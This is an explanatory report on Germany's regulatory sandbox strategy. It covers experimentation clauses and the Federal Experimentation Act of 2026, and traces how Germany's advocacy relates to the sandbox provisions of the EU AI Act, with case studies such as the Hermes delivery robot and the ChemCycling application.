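# Germany's regulatory sandbox strategy and the AI Act's sandboxes

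## What a regulatory sandbox is and how the ministry's strategy sets one up

A regulatory sandbox (in German *Reallabor*) is a time-limited trial of an innovation under conditions as realistic as possible. The competent authority takes part, and one aim is to learn whether the law should change. In Germany, companies, research institutes and public authorities have tested delivery robots, drones, ride-sharing services and video medical consultations this way. The Federal Economics Ministry has promoted sandboxes since 2018, and its push for a general law led to the Federal Experimentation Act (*Bundeserprobungsgesetz*), which the Bundestag passed on 25 June 2026. The EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes, in which providers develop and test AI systems under supervision before marketing them.

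The economics ministry's abbreviation was BMWi until 2021 and BMWK until 2025, and has been BMWE since. In 2025 the federal government created the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (the digital ministry), which is responsible for carrying out the AI Act in Germany.

### The parts of a sandbox

The term "regulatory sandbox" has no generally accepted definition. BMWi's *Making space for innovation* (2019), the ministry's handbook for people who want to set up a sandbox, gives a definition with three parts. A sandbox is a test area, limited in time and space, where people can try out a technology or business model in real life. It makes use of legal leeway, usually an exemption, because the people who wrote the existing rules could not foresee the innovation. And it serves an interest in what lawmakers can learn from the trial, which the German edition, BMWi's *Freiräume für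 Innovationen* (2019), calls a *regulatorisches Erkenntnisinteresse*. An authority has to grant any exemption and supervise its use. VDI Technologiezentrum's *Startschuss für den zweiten „Innovationspreis Reallabore“* (2021), an announcement by the consultancy that helps the ministry run its sandbox prize, adds a fourth feature, a high degree of novelty.

Legal leeway is the least essential of these parts. BMWi also advises organisers who must run their trial without an exemption because they can't find one, and such a trial may still teach lawmakers something about the existing rules. Regulatory learning is harder to omit, because in the ministry's view a sandbox leads to better rules only if its results are used to decide whether and how to change the law. The ministry also rejects the idea that sandboxes exist to lower safety standards, because in many new fields the law is unclear or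 nobody has written suitable rules yet.

German researchers used the word *Reallabor* in another sense before the ministry adopted it. In the social sciences, it means an experimental space where scientists and citizens look together for answers to a social problem, such as climate change or an ageing population. Such a project may need no exemption and may have no bearing on legislation. The ministry added to the confusion by giving the name *Reallabore der Energiewende* to a programme that funded industrial-scale tests of energy technology with €100 million a year from 2019 to 2022. The ministry chose 20 of 90 proposals in the programme's first contest, according to Invest in Saxony-Anhalt's *Winner of the ideas competition "Reallabore der Energiewende"* (2019). That contest was for research funding and is separate from the prize for regulatory sandboxes, which the ministry launched later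 in 2019.

### The strategy of 2018

Peter Altmaier, then economics minister, launched the sandbox strategy in December 2018. Its first pillar is legal leeway. The ministry wanted many more laws to contain experimentation clauses, which let an authority allow limited, temporary departures from a law's rules for a trial. It also wanted firms and authorities to make better use of existing clauses. The second pillar is information and contacts. According to BMWK's strategy page, organisers of quite different projects face the same questions about permits, partners, liability and state aid, and the effort of answering them often stops promising ideas. Under the third pillar, the ministry runs its own projects and awards prizes to other organisers' projects. The ideas are to come mainly from companies, researchers and regions.

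An interministerial working group first met on 27 November 2018, shortly before the launch. In spring 2019 the ministry set up a coordinating office, which answers questions from organisers and works with other ministries on new clauses. A network for practitioners had about 400 members by July 2019. When the ministry asked the network to comment on its draft guidelines that spring, 83 participants sent more than 100 comments. About a third came from research institutes and universities, 30% from companies, and less than a tenth from federal, state and municipal authorities, although these authorities have to grant the exemptions.

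The economics ministry needs other ministries and state parliaments because few of the relevant laws are its own. BMWi lists twenty experimentation clauses that German law offered for testing new technology in 2019, but doesn't claim the list is complete. Seven are in federal rules on road traffic, aviation and passenger transport, which the transport ministry handles. Nine are in laws of the Länder, the federal states. The remaining four concern trade, energy, regional subsidies and electronic trust services, which are closer to the economics ministry's field. So the ministry can commission legal opinions, draft model wording and lobby for it, but another ministry or a state parliament usually has to put the clause into the law. A city authority or, in medicine, a doctors' chamber then often decides on individual permits.

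### Preparation and planning

The handbook is based on a study by VDI Technologiezentrum and the law firm Bird & Bird, which included six case studies, and on the network's comments on the draft. It starts with the purpose of the trial, on which the partners often differ. A company wants to see how customers respond, and perhaps also to advertise its product or argue for friendlier rules. A city may care about traffic or emissions, and a federal authority about how an existing rule affects the new technology. BMWi therefore advises the partners to agree on common aims in writing at the outset and to think about indicators at the same time. In the Teleclinic trial in Baden-Württemberg, in which doctors treated patients by video from November 2017, the indicators included the number of sessions and the number of patients the doctors referred to an ordinary practice.

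The organisers then have to decide whom to involve and how closely. The applicant and the authority that grants the exemption normally belong to the core group, which decides on the design. Suppliers of essentials, such as insurance or a technical inspection, are less closely involved, and people who can make introductions or lend public support are less involved still. If a core partner is sceptical, the organisers can build trust through regular talks or bring in third parties. BMWi thinks political backing is particularly useful when an authority has the discretion to approve a trial but hesitates to use it.

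Organizers with an existing network don't have to search for partners, and the members already trust each other and know who does what in the administration. Building a network from scratch can take years. Teleclinic's operator spent two and a half years building one with insurers, doctors, pharmacies and the doctors' chamber before its trial began. For larger groups, BMWi suggests a central manager and a cooperation agreement that sets out who decides what.

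On sensitive subjects, residents' support also matters, and a trial can itself increase it. BMWi cites Stockholm, which tested a congestion charge for half a year in 2006. The number of cars fell by 20%, support for the charge rose from 30% to 53% of the population, and the city kept it.

The last part of the planning covers time and money. For SINTEG, a large programme of energy trials with its own ordinance, the ministry expected one-off costs of €60,000 and ongoing costs of €69,000 on the public side. It estimated that notifications and applications alone would cost the companies about €102,500 at the start and €167,500 over the course of the programme.

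A company that pays for its own trial avoids the question of state aid. Public money can make a trial possible, as with the Baden-Württemberg testbed for self-driving vehicles, which received €2.5 million from the state's transport ministry and another €2.5 million for research. But the public body then has to check the support against EU state aid rules. It can show that the money is provided on normal market terms, or that it falls under the General Block Exemption Regulation, which exempts certain kinds of aid from prior approval. If neither applies, it can seek an informal understanding with the European Commission or formally notify the aid. The federal ministry held an informal review with the Commission before it set up SINTEG.

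### The legal basis

The organisers first have to find out whether they need an exemption, and from which provision. If a rule stands in the way, BMWi sees three options. The obvious one is to use an existing exemption or experimentation clause, because the clause often names the competent authority and other projects may already have used it. If there is none, the organisers can try to persuade the legislature to write one, which takes considerable time even when it works. Or they can change the trial so that it breaks no rule, though they may then learn less than they had hoped. In Lemgo, where Fraunhofer researchers wanted to use AI to influence traffic flows, the team programmed its recordings to comply with data protection law and announced the measurements in the press.

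A trial can face several legal obstacles at once, as the telemedicine trial Teleclinic did. The model professional code for German doctors ruled out treatment by telemedicine alone, and the Medicinal Products Act barred pharmacies from dispensing prescription drugs unless doctor and patient had first been in direct contact. Teleclinic could offer remote treatment because the doctors' chamber of Baden-Württemberg could permit model projects under its own code. The operator also promised to send prescriptions only to established pharmacies, and on that basis the supervisory agencies approved an exemption for private patients.

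It is worth looking for an authority that has handled a similar case. In 2016, when DHL wanted to fly medicine by drone to the Winklmoosalm, an Alpine pasture in Bavaria, it could draw on its experience with permits for two earlier drone projects, in Bonn and on the island of Juist. ioki, which tested a self-driving bus in the Bavarian town of Bad Birnbach, had no such precedent. It first had to find out who was responsible at local, regional and state level, and that alone took a lot of time, even with a supportive mayor.

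Insurers hesitate to cover liability for a trial when they cannot calculate the risk. BMWi suggests asking the company's current insurer first, because an existing policy may already cover the trial or need only a small change. If that fails, it suggests approaching the insurers of similar sandboxes. The AutoNOMOS project, which tested a self-driving car on public roads in Berlin, found cover after a long search at a nominal €50,000 a year and paid for it with advertising on the vehicle. In a Belgian project in Mechelen, the manufacturer carried the liability instead and reduced the risk by having a representative ride in the vehicle. The authority can also be liable for damage if it grants an exemption unlawfully. It may therefore want the applicant to release it from claims by third parties, though whether it can insist on this depends on the case.

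### Design, supervision and evaluation

A trial has to last long enough to give valid results, but not so long that the exception becomes the norm. Some clauses set a maximum, which is four years in the Carriage of Passengers Act. Within such limits, BMWi sees merit in starting small and adding time or territory once the trial has met certain criteria, such as a period without accidents. The right place depends on the question the trial is meant to answer. Deutsche Bahn chose 25 km of track in the Erzgebirge for its tests because hardly any trains run there except a few for tourists, and because the staff had worked on technical developments before.

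The authority that sets the legal conditions usually supervises the trial. The partners should agree in advance on what happens after a critical event and who can halt or change the trial.

They also have to choose who evaluates the results. An outside evaluator costs money but has experience with the methods and is more likely to notice when a company behaves strategically during the trial to get the rules it wants. That is a strong reason to use an independent evaluator when lawmakers will rely on the findings. Some experimentation clauses already require a scientific evaluation. The authority can demand reports on complaints, accidents, damage or emissions, but these take work to write and read, so BMWi recommends that the partners limit them to what the agreed aims require. The partners should also decide early who will receive the findings, because regulators can't learn from the trial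 unless someone passes the findings to the body that can change the rule.

### The innovation prizes

The ministry awarded its Innovation Prize for Regulatory Sandboxes in 2020 and 2022. *Regulatory sandboxes to be awarded prize* (Rusch, 2019) reported that companies, administrations and research institutions could enter planned, ongoing or completed sandboxes in the first round until 19 February 2020. Nine projects won, and the ministry presented them at an online event on 26 May 2020. BMWK does not say how many entries that round received.

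The second round opened on 10 November 2021 with three categories: *Rückblicke* (retrospects) for completed sandboxes, *Einblicke* (insights) and *Ausblicke* (outlooks). An independent jury could choose up to three winners in each, according to VDI Technologiezentrum. The ministry received 101 applications, according to HTWK Leipzig's *Solarfassade von Leipziger Forschenden erzielt 3. Platz beim Innovationspreis Reallabore* (2022). At the ceremony on 31 May 2022, the ministry also awarded a special prize for sustainability, and some 300 audience members voted on the ranking. Third place went to the Leipzig university's own project, a façade with solar panels on a company building in Bad Rappenau that produces about 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. HTWK Leipzig describes the façade's design and yield but no rule that stood in its way, so at least one of the honours seems to have gone to a good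 technical demonstration more than to a test of the law.

RealLabHH, a set of digital mobility trials in Hamburg, won first prize for completed projects in 2022. The consortium, led by the city's transit company Hochbahn, finished ahead of eight competitors (Hochbahn, *Innovationspreis für das RealLabHH*, 2022). Around 32 companies and institutions took part between summer 2020 and late 2021 (Hamburg Business, *RealLabHH scoops innovation prize*). One group, including Siemens Mobility, BMW and the German Aerospace Center, worked on a digital version of the St Andrew's cross, the warning sign at level crossings (HPI, *RealLabHH is one of the winners of the innovation award "Reallabore"*, 2022). The partners drew up recommendations for municipalities, and six of the eight trial services continued after the project ended. Those services evidently worked well enough to keep, but their continuation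 doesn't show whether any rule changed.

### A delivery robot in Hamburg

An older Hamburg trial, which ended before the prize existed, shows more clearly how a legal obstacle was handled and what followed. The parcel company Hermes wanted to deliver parcels with a self-driving pavement robot from Starship Technologies. It was unclear how the German Road Traffic Regulations classified such a machine. Hamburg's interior authority gave Hermes an individual operating permit, with exemptions from those regulations and from the rules on vehicle registration. In return, it asked for the kind of liability insurance that a road vehicle needs and a release from all third-party claims.

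The trial ran from 9 September 2016 to 31 March 2017, within 3 km of Hermes parcel shops in three districts. The robot could deliver only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., in daylight and good visibility. The interior authority had made clear it would stop the trial after a traffic accident. Police departments received training and a copy of the exemption, and were to pass on complaints and accident reports. According to BMWi, the project cost Hermes about €100,000, partly for the technical inspection of the robot, and required several person-months of work by the city's authorities.

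Afterwards, the interior authority drafted a proposal on the conditions for licensing such robots. The conference of senior federal and Länder transport officials accepted it and sent it to the federal transport ministry, which asked the Federal Highway Research Institute to identify the legal barriers. In July 2019, more than two years after the last delivery, BMWi reported this request but no change in the law.

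The transport ministry went further with a trial of extra-long lorries, which it led from 2012 to 2016 with the same research institute. From the start of 2017, it allowed the lorries into regular operation on certain routes. It probably helped that the ministry was also in charge of the rules, whereas Hamburg could only pass its findings to higher authorities.

### The ChemCycling application

The application for a ChemCycling sandbox never reached the trial stage. Chemical recycling takes plastic waste that is too mixed or dirty for mechanical recycling, and would otherwise be incinerated, and turns it back into raw material. The German academy of engineering sciences, acatech, had recommended a sandbox for it in 2020. *Lernende Regulatorik als Innovationstreiber*, a 2023 acatech paper by Jagdhuber and Süssenguth, reports that eight consortia joined the initiative and wanted to test the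 whole value chain, but still had no approval after more than two years.

Martin Brudermüller, one of that paper's two editors, had an interest in the project. The paper lists him and one of its two reviewers under the chemical company BASF SE. ChemCycling is a registered trademark of BASF (BASF, 2025), and Brudermüller, speaking as chairman of its board, called it "our ChemCycling project" in a statement reproduced in Plastech's *BASF for the first time makes products with chemically recycled plastics*. Jagdhuber and Süssenguth print the affiliations but do not name the applicants or say whose project ChemCycling is, so a reader cannot tell whether BASF was among the eight consortia. Their account of the failure rests on one-hour background interviews with unnamed people in autumn 2022. Although they also spoke to the ministry, the paper does not give any authority's reasons for withholding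 approval. The long wait is easy to believe, but the paper's explanation for it, and the case for a new law built on that explanation, call for more caution.

The interviewees blamed a disagreement about what a *Reallabor* is and when the state should make one possible. The German Packaging Act was also an obstacle, because it does not put chemical recycling on a par with mechanical recycling. Most of the consortia would have needed an experimentation clause to test production on a larger scale in Germany. Hermes had been able to use exemptions already in the traffic rules, which a city authority could grant. On this account, no experimentation clause existed for ChemCycling, so the remaining options were the slow route through the legislature or a move to the Netherlands or France, where the process had political support and legal certainty. The interviewees wanted the government to go ahead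 with the trial without waiting for the general sandbox law, which the Bundestag did not pass until June 2026.

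## Experimentation clauses and the federal law on sandboxes

Article 20 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires the administration to follow the law. Officials have to apply a rule even if they think it is outdated, because only the legislature can change a law, and a ministry can change an ordinance only if the legislature has given it the power. If an authority waived a rule for a trial without a legal basis, its permit would be unlawful and a court could annul it. Hamburg's interior authority could let the Hermes robot onto the pavement only because the traffic rules already allowed exemptions.

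Where a law does not already allow exceptions, the legislature can add an experimentation clause that does. A German clause can relax only German rules, so an exception to an EU regulation has to come from EU law.

### What a clause has to settle

The Federal Experimentation Act adds several clauses to other laws. The most complete is a new section 13 of the Online Access Act, which concerns the European digital identity wallet, an app for proving one's identity and storing official documents. The clause appears in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Stärkung des Innovations- und Wirtschaftsstandorts Deutschland durch Erprobungsfreiräume* (2026), the printed text of the act as the Bundestag passed it. The clause is a useful model for drafting or judging others.

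The clause first states its purpose, which is to test departures from the Online Access Act so that Germany can provide the wallet. It then lists the provisions concerned: two paragraphs of section 2 and all of sections 3, 7, 8, 8a and 9. The rest of the law continues to apply. Without such a list, the authority would have to guess how far it may go, and a cautious authority would probably refuse.

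The digital ministry decides on the departures, and each decision takes effect when the ministry announces it in the Federal Gazette. It must weigh the risks first. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the digital committee's report giving its reasons for the act, adds that the ministry must weigh them in agreement with the Federal Office for Information Security. On data protection questions, the ministry also needs the agreement of the federal data protection commissioner. The trial may use real data and real users, so the clause makes participation voluntary and requires the wallet's provider to explain the risks beforehand. The EU's requirements still apply, including the "high" security level for setting up a wallet.

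Departures may last at most two years. When setting the period, the ministry must consider how long it needs to obtain meaningful findings. It should then have the departures evaluated by scientific methods within another two years. "Should" (*soll*) in a German statute binds an authority in normal cases but leaves room for exceptions.

The same act also adds section 14b to the Youth Protection Act, which lets the industry's self-regulation bodies test automated systems for the age rating of films and games. According to the Bundestag committee, such systems use questionnaires, AI and spot checks. The clause names the purpose, the federal agency that gives permission and the maximum duration. It doesn't require an evaluation, and it has no safeguards of its own beyond the agency's permission. The agency can attach conditions, but anyone who wants to judge the quality of the automated ratings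 in 2029 will depend on what information it asked for.

### From the concept of 2021 to the vote of June 2026

The economics ministry presented a concept for a general sandbox law in 2021 and held an online consultation in 2023. The Bundestag committee lists the obstacles that this consultation, earlier surveys and a conference revealed. Innovators often didn't know which authority to approach or how good their chances were. Many authorities had little experience with sandboxes, and some avoided risk. Findings from completed trials often didn't reach the people who write the laws.

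The government proposed a bill in late 2024, but it lapsed at the end of the legislative term. The parliamentary groups of the new coalition, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, revived the project, and the Bundestag first debated their bill on 23 May 2025. It debated an identical government bill on 10 July. The AfD called the text a copy of the bill by Robert Habeck, the previous economics minister.

A year after the first debate, the bill had changed a great deal. The digital ministry (BMDS) published an *Entwurf einer Formulierungshilfe für einen Änderungsantrag*, draft wording for an amendment that the coalition groups could table. According to a government cover note that Table.Media put online, the main changes were that the Reallabore-Gesetz became the Bundeserprobungsgesetz and gained a general experimentation clause for trying out faster, cheaper or more digital administrative procedures.

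Eight experts testified at a public hearing on 20 May 2026. They included the federal data protection commissioner and representatives of the digital industry association Bitkom and the German Trade Union Confederation. The public-law professor Krönke Lieb (2026), who also testified, based his written statement on the amended draft, so the experts had access to the new general clause. According to the SPD, the coalition improved the bill further after the hearing, mainly by cutting the deadline for reviewing results from twelve months to six. On 24 June the committee recommended the amended bill with the votes of the CDU/CSU and SPD. Die Linke voted against it, and the AfD and the Greens abstained. The Bundestag passed the bill the next day.

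The last documented stage is the act's arrival in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder governments, on 4 September 2026, with a deadline of 25 September. The act's opening formula refers to the Bundesrat's consent, so the act cannot become law merely because the deadline has passed. Reuters' *Weniger Bürokratie* (2026) reported that the chamber approved several laws against bureaucracy on 25 September, but the two it described concern child benefit and environmental stickers for electric cars. The act would enter into force the day after its promulgation, but whether it has done so is not established. An organiser who wants to rely on the act can first check whether it has appeared in the Federal Law Gazette.

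### The general clause for public bodies

The general clause in Section 3 allows departures from federal rules on administrative procedure, form and responsibilities, and on the staff and equipment of authorities. An authority could use it to test a new way of identifying applicants online, or to go without an officer it is legally required to appoint. The clause does not allow departures from substantive law, the rules on what people and companies must or may do. A town could change how it handles permit applications, but not the conditions for getting a permit.

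The clause also applies only where the relevant law has no suitable experimentation clause of its own. The trial must be expected to produce findings that hold elsewhere, and it must still achieve the protective purpose of the rule from which it departs. EU law, the constitution and treaties set further limits. The clause excludes tax obligations and the reporting duties for social insurance contributions. It also excludes some procedural rules because departing from them could weaken the substantive rules behind them, and the committee gives the law on environmental impact assessment as an example. The clause doesn't apply to the courts, criminal prosecution or proceedings before the patent office.

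Only public bodies that carry out federal law may apply. These include municipalities, professional chambers and federal agencies. In the committee's view, they also include private-law institutions that carry out federal law. A company can at most suggest a trial to the authority it deals with.

The application must name the rules concerned, state how long the trial will last, and explain how it will achieve the rules' purpose by other means. A federal authority applies to the federal ministry in charge of the rule. A Land or municipal authority applies to the highest competent authority of its Land, usually a ministry, which needs the federal ministry's agreement to approve the application. The digital ministry receives a copy and can mediate if another ministry objects, but it cannot overrule anyone. The decision should come within three months, but a late decision has no consequences.

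A permit can run for up to four years, and the authority can obtain one extension of up to four more years. It has to publish the scope of the trial before starting. The body that granted the permit can withdraw it after hearing the applicant. The federal ministry can exclude certain rules from the clause by ordinance, without the Bundesrat's consent. Any trial that conflicts with the ordinance ends automatically.

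Within six months of the end of a trial, the federal ministry must examine whether to change the rule permanently. The applicant and the National Regulatory Control Council, an independent body that checks the costs of new legislation, take part in this examination. The ministry may leave the rule as it is, but according to the committee, the government's three-yearly report to the Bundestag must cover cases in which a tested procedure proved suitable for general use but the government did not adopt it.

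### Companies and sectoral clauses

Sections 6 to 10 of the Federal Experimentation Act govern how authorities use the experimentation clauses in sectoral laws, but they don't replace those clauses. A company that wants to test a product still needs a clause in the law for its sector, such as the Carriage of Passengers Act, the Postal Act or the Road Traffic Act. AI has a separate sandbox under the German AI implementation act.

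Under section 6, an authority with discretion over a permit must consider the promotion of innovation and what the trial could teach lawmakers. The committee justifies this on economic grounds, arguing that a trial of self-driving cars may produce knowledge about AI that is useful in quite different industries, but that a traffic authority looks only at traffic and therefore approves fewer trials than would be good for the country. The argument is plausible, though the committee gives no figures on refusals to support it. The new duty is mild, since the authority can still refuse if it finds that other interests matter more.

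Under Section 7, the first permit must be long enough for the trial to fulfil its purpose. The authority can extend it up to twice, each time by the period named in the sectoral clause, if the original conditions still hold and the trial has proved itself. If the authority does not respond to an extension request within a month, the request counts as approved. These rules apply only as far as they do not conflict with the sectoral law.

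The new section 208a of the Telecommunications Act, for example, lets the Federal Network Agency exempt network operators and service providers from obligations under Part 6 of that act, which deals with radio frequencies, so that they can test new technology. A permit should last no more than two years. The section doesn't mention extensions, but it expressly leaves the rules of the Federal Experimentation Act unaffected, so a permit can be extended twice, by two years each time, up to a normal maximum of six years. A trial that began in January 2027 could run until the end of 2032. The evaluation should follow within two years of the permit's expiry. If that period counts from the end of the last extension, the evaluation might not be ready until the end of 2034. In the meantime, the operator has to report regularly to the agency, which includes the main results in its annual report.

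Trials of automated age ratings can last four years at most. Section 14b also allows two years at first, but it permits only one extension, of up to two years, and this specific rule displaces the two extensions in section 7. Section 14b has no rule for cases where the agency fails to answer a request, so the one-month rule probably still applies.

| Legal basis | Who runs or requests the trial | First period | Extensions | Normal maximum |
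|---|---|---|---|---|
| General clause (sections 3 and 4) | Public bodies | Up to 4 years | One, up to 4 years | 8 years |
| Telecommunications Act, section 208a | Network operators and service providers | Up to 2 years | Two, 2 years each | 6 years |
| Youth Protection Act, section 14b | Self-regulation bodies | Up to 2 years | One, up to 2 years | 4 years |
| Basic business register, section 12 | Economics ministry | Up to 3 years | Two, 2 years each | 7 years |

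It is less clear whether trials under older clauses can be extended. The Postal Act allows trials of three years, and the Carriage of Passengers Act now allows five, up from four in 2019. The committee writes that an authority can extend a trial twice by the period in the clause, which would give a new transport service up to fifteen years. But one could also argue that a statutory maximum of five years rules out any extension. Organisers who need more time would benefit from settling this with the authority before the first permit expires.

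The one-month rule also has a weakness, because a slow authority can extend a telecommunications trial by two years without anyone checking whether the trial has succeeded. The committee considers this acceptable because the authority examined the dangers before the first permit and the terms of the trial stay the same. For the same reason, the committee did not apply the rule to first applications.

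### From the innovation portal to a task of the ministry

The general clause and the sectoral clauses in Articles 2 to 7 were added to the bill that the coalition reintroduced in 2025. That bill had consisted mainly of common rules for sandboxes and a federal innovation portal meant to support organisers, share knowledge and help lawmakers learn from trials. The committee renamed the law because its scope had grown so much.

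The act no longer mentions the portal. Section 8 instead obliges the economics ministry to advise organisers, bring them together and collect information about trials. Anyone from business, research, the administration or civil society must be able to report a legal obstacle to the ministry or propose a new experimentation clause. In its reasons, the committee expects most of this to happen on a digital platform and rules out a physical office. The SPD said in committee that the coalition had strengthened the portal. The portal's functions have largely survived, but because the law no longer requires one, a later minister could organise the work quite differently.

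An authority that approves a sandbox under a sectoral clause must inform the economics ministry and, if the ministry asks, state how many applications it has refused. The ministry compiles the findings in a monitoring report "at regular intervals", with no fixed date. The other ministries then have six months to examine whatever concerns their own laws, and they decide how thoroughly to do so.

### Objections to the act

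In *Im Namen der Innovation, ohne demokratische Kontrolle*, an article for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Menhard (2026) argues that the act violates democratic principles, scientific standards and transparency. Die Linke argued similarly in the committee that the administration would be able to decide on the application of laws without further involvement of the parliament that passed them, and that the risk of abuse was high.

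The coalition can point to the narrow terms of the general clause, which leaves substantive law unchanged. The CDU/CSU described the act as a sign of trust in the people who apply the law every day, and promised that the government's report after three years would show where corrections were needed. That is rather late, because a four-year trial that began when the act took effect would already be three quarters over. The ministries, not the Bundestag, have the power to stop whole groups of trials by ordinance. Still, parliament wrote the limits itself and can repeal the clause, and most of the rules at issue concern forms and responsibilities. The objection would be much stronger if authorities could suspend citizens' rights or safety requirements.

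The critics have a stronger case on transparency. A public body must announce a trial under the general clause in advance, but the act does not require this for company trials under sectoral clauses. The economics ministry receives reports on the results of these company trials only if the company and the authority both agree to send them, and it may publish them only if no participant objects. The committee argues that information about sandboxes was often lost because no central office collected it, and that companies need to protect their trade secrets. Central collection is an improvement, but a company whose product failed has little reason to agree to publication, so the published reports will probably make sandboxes look more successful than they are.

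The AfD complained that authorities could decide arbitrarily because the act does not require them to give reasons, and that disputes over responsibility could cause delays. It acknowledged that the coalition had already reduced the potential for abuse and narrowed who can apply. Its worry about delays is reasonable where a trial affects the rules of several ministries, since each has to agree.

The dispute over evaluation concerns the purpose of the act. Die Linke argued that lawmakers cannot learn from sandboxes unless a scientific evaluation is compulsory. The SPD replied that the coalition had stressed scientific standards so that results would be reliable and transferable. But it did so in the reasons, and the same passage makes clear that section 6 creates no duty to evaluate. The committee feared that excessive demands could prevent some trials. This concern is fair for a start-up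 with a small pilot project but less convincing for large or risky trials, and the legislature could have required an evaluation only for those.

The Greens supported the common definitions but abstained because they found the act too focused on economic innovation and on the approval of trials. They said it lacked a systematic way to turn successful trials into new law. Even the act's help with approval is limited. It gives companies no right to a permit and sets no deadline for the first decision, and companies in sectors without an experimentation clause still have to wait for the legislature. The consortia that wanted to test chemical recycling of plastics could now report their problem to the economics ministry, but they would still need a new clause. The CDU/CSU argued that ideas could now be put into practice quickly, partly because of the new sectoral clauses. These clauses give new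 options to telecommunications companies and makers of medical practice software. Aviation companies have to wait, because Article 7 only authorises an ordinance on airspace sandboxes, and no one can apply until the ordinance exists.

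## German advocacy and the AI Act's rules on sandboxes

Once the European Commission planned common rules for AI, Germany had to seek any leeway from them at EU level. The federal government started doing so in 2020, a year before the Commission had a draft.

### What Germany asked for in 2020

In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission suggested that high-risk AI systems should pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the legal requirements, before they reach the market. Germany's federal government agreed in its written reply but noted that such assessments take time and money. It suggested considering exceptions for research and science, and mentioned *Reallabore* (regulatory sandboxes) in brackets. It also wanted the EU to combine its planned AI test centres with sandboxes, and said sandboxes could aim at deregulation as long as safety standards stayed in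 place. The reply names no ministry, so these requests are treated here as those of the whole government.

In the second half of 2020, Germany held the presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws. On 16 November the governments adopted the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on Regulatory sandboxes and experimentation clauses* (2020). They described sandboxes as frameworks for testing innovations for a limited time, in a limited part of a sector or area, under regulatory supervision and with safeguards. The tests should take place in a real-world environment "where appropriate". The governments noted that experimentation clauses often provide the legal basis for sandboxes, and asked the Commission to list the main clauses in EU law and identify fields where more of them could help. They also insisted on fair competition and respect for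 existing levels of protection.

The ideas in the conclusions closely resemble the economics ministry's 2018 strategy. Germany held the presidency, which chairs the meetings and prepares the drafts, so it very probably shaped the text. But such conclusions don't bind the Commission. They also list sandbox projects that the Commission had already announced, including one for blockchain technology, so it didn't need Germany to introduce it to the idea. The Council of the European Union's *State of play on the use of regulatory sandboxes* (2021) later took up the conclusions' request that member states exchange experience.

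### Germany in the negotiations of 2021 to 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Germany's outgoing government took no position on the draft because of that year's election, according to the Bundestag's *Vorhaben der Bundesregierung bei der Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2022), a government answer to a parliamentary question. The new government made the economics and justice ministries jointly responsible for the negotiations, while the ministry for digital affairs and transport presented the agreed position in the Council of telecommunications ministers. The economics ministry, which sent the answer, said the government was examining improvements for sandboxes and might raise them in the negotiations.

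The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), sent to member states in September 2022, contains Germany's comments on a draft by the Czech presidency. Germany supported a new article on testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside sandboxes, and cited the 2020 conclusions in its favour. It also wanted member states to help small firms take part in sandboxes. Many companies, especially start-ups, had told the government that they needed a contact point. However, Germany questioned a plan to exempt the smallest firms from running a quality management system, on the grounds that the risks of an AI system don't depend on the size of its provider.

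The sandbox was probably not the German government's main concern. The SPD-Fraktion's *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022) welcomed the government's comments and singled out its objection to a looser risk classification. In November 2022 Germany supported the Council's negotiating position in a formal declaration, the Council of the European Union's *Statement by Germany* (2022). The declaration doesn't mention sandboxes either, and refers to separate written comments for the improvements Germany still wanted.

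In August 2023 the economics ministry answered another parliamentary question, about how long sandboxes and real-world tests should last. According to the Bundestag's *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung* (2023), the government thought it difficult to set a single period for all of them, because the right length depends on each project's complexity and scope.

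Some German politicians found the government too passive. The digital ministers of the Länder, meeting as the Digitalministertreffen D16 (2022), urged it to negotiate with more commitment and a clear focus on innovation. A paper critical of the coalition, printed by the Bundestag, blamed disagreement among the three governing parties and their ministries. These critics had political reasons to complain, but they were right that responsibilities were split.

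### How sandboxes became compulsory

Articles 53 and 54 of the Commission's proposal described how sandboxes should work but left each member state free to decide whether to have one. The Council kept that freedom in its negotiating position of 6 December 2022 (Council of the European Union, *Allgemeine Ausrichtung*, 2022). The European Parliament's position of June 2023 instead required every member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by the day the regulation applied, and the final text of 2024 contains such a duty.

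| Question | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must each country have a sandbox? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are participants safe from fines? | No exemption | Yes, if they follow the plan and the guidance | Yes, on similar conditions | Yes, on similar conditions |
| What is a successful exit worth? | Not settled | Authorities could take the documents into account | Presumption of conformity for the requirements assessed | Authorities must take the documents into account positively |

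Germany voted for the Council's version, in which sandboxes were optional. That version was a compromise, which the Council adopted unanimously, so the vote doesn't show what Germany would have preferred. It is not established whether Germany wanted sandboxes to be mandatory.

The German request that most closely matches the final Act concerns help for small firms. Germany proposed using existing contact points and adding "assistance for participation in AI regulatory sandboxes" to the article on support for small firms. Article 62 now directs member states to use existing channels to advise small firms, including on participation in sandboxes. Germany's proposal came before the final text, but other governments may have asked for the same thing, and no document shows why the drafters added the words.

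The other similarities are weaker evidence of German influence. The Act ties the length of participation to a project's complexity and scale, much as the economics ministry did in August 2023, but the Council had long since fixed its position by then. Real-world testing was already in the draft that Germany praised. Germany's boldest idea, that a sandbox might exempt a project from conformity assessment, was left out of the Act. The German government supported sandboxes early and consistently, but its effect on Articles 57 to 59 is unproven.

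### From application to exit

The Act classes software that assesses housing benefit claims as high-risk. A company developing such software must therefore meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy before selling it.

Under Article 58, a sandbox must be open to any provider that applies and meets its criteria, which must be transparent and fair. A provider may apply together with a future user, such as a city's housing office. The authority must tell applicants its decision within three months. Participation is free for small and medium-sized companies, except for exceptional costs that the authority may recover. The Commission sets the detailed procedure in an implementing act.

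Once admitted, the company agrees on a sandbox plan with the authority. The plan describes what the company will develop, train, test or validate, for how long and under what conditions. If the housing office wants to try the software on real claims, the company and the authority must also agree on safeguards for that test.

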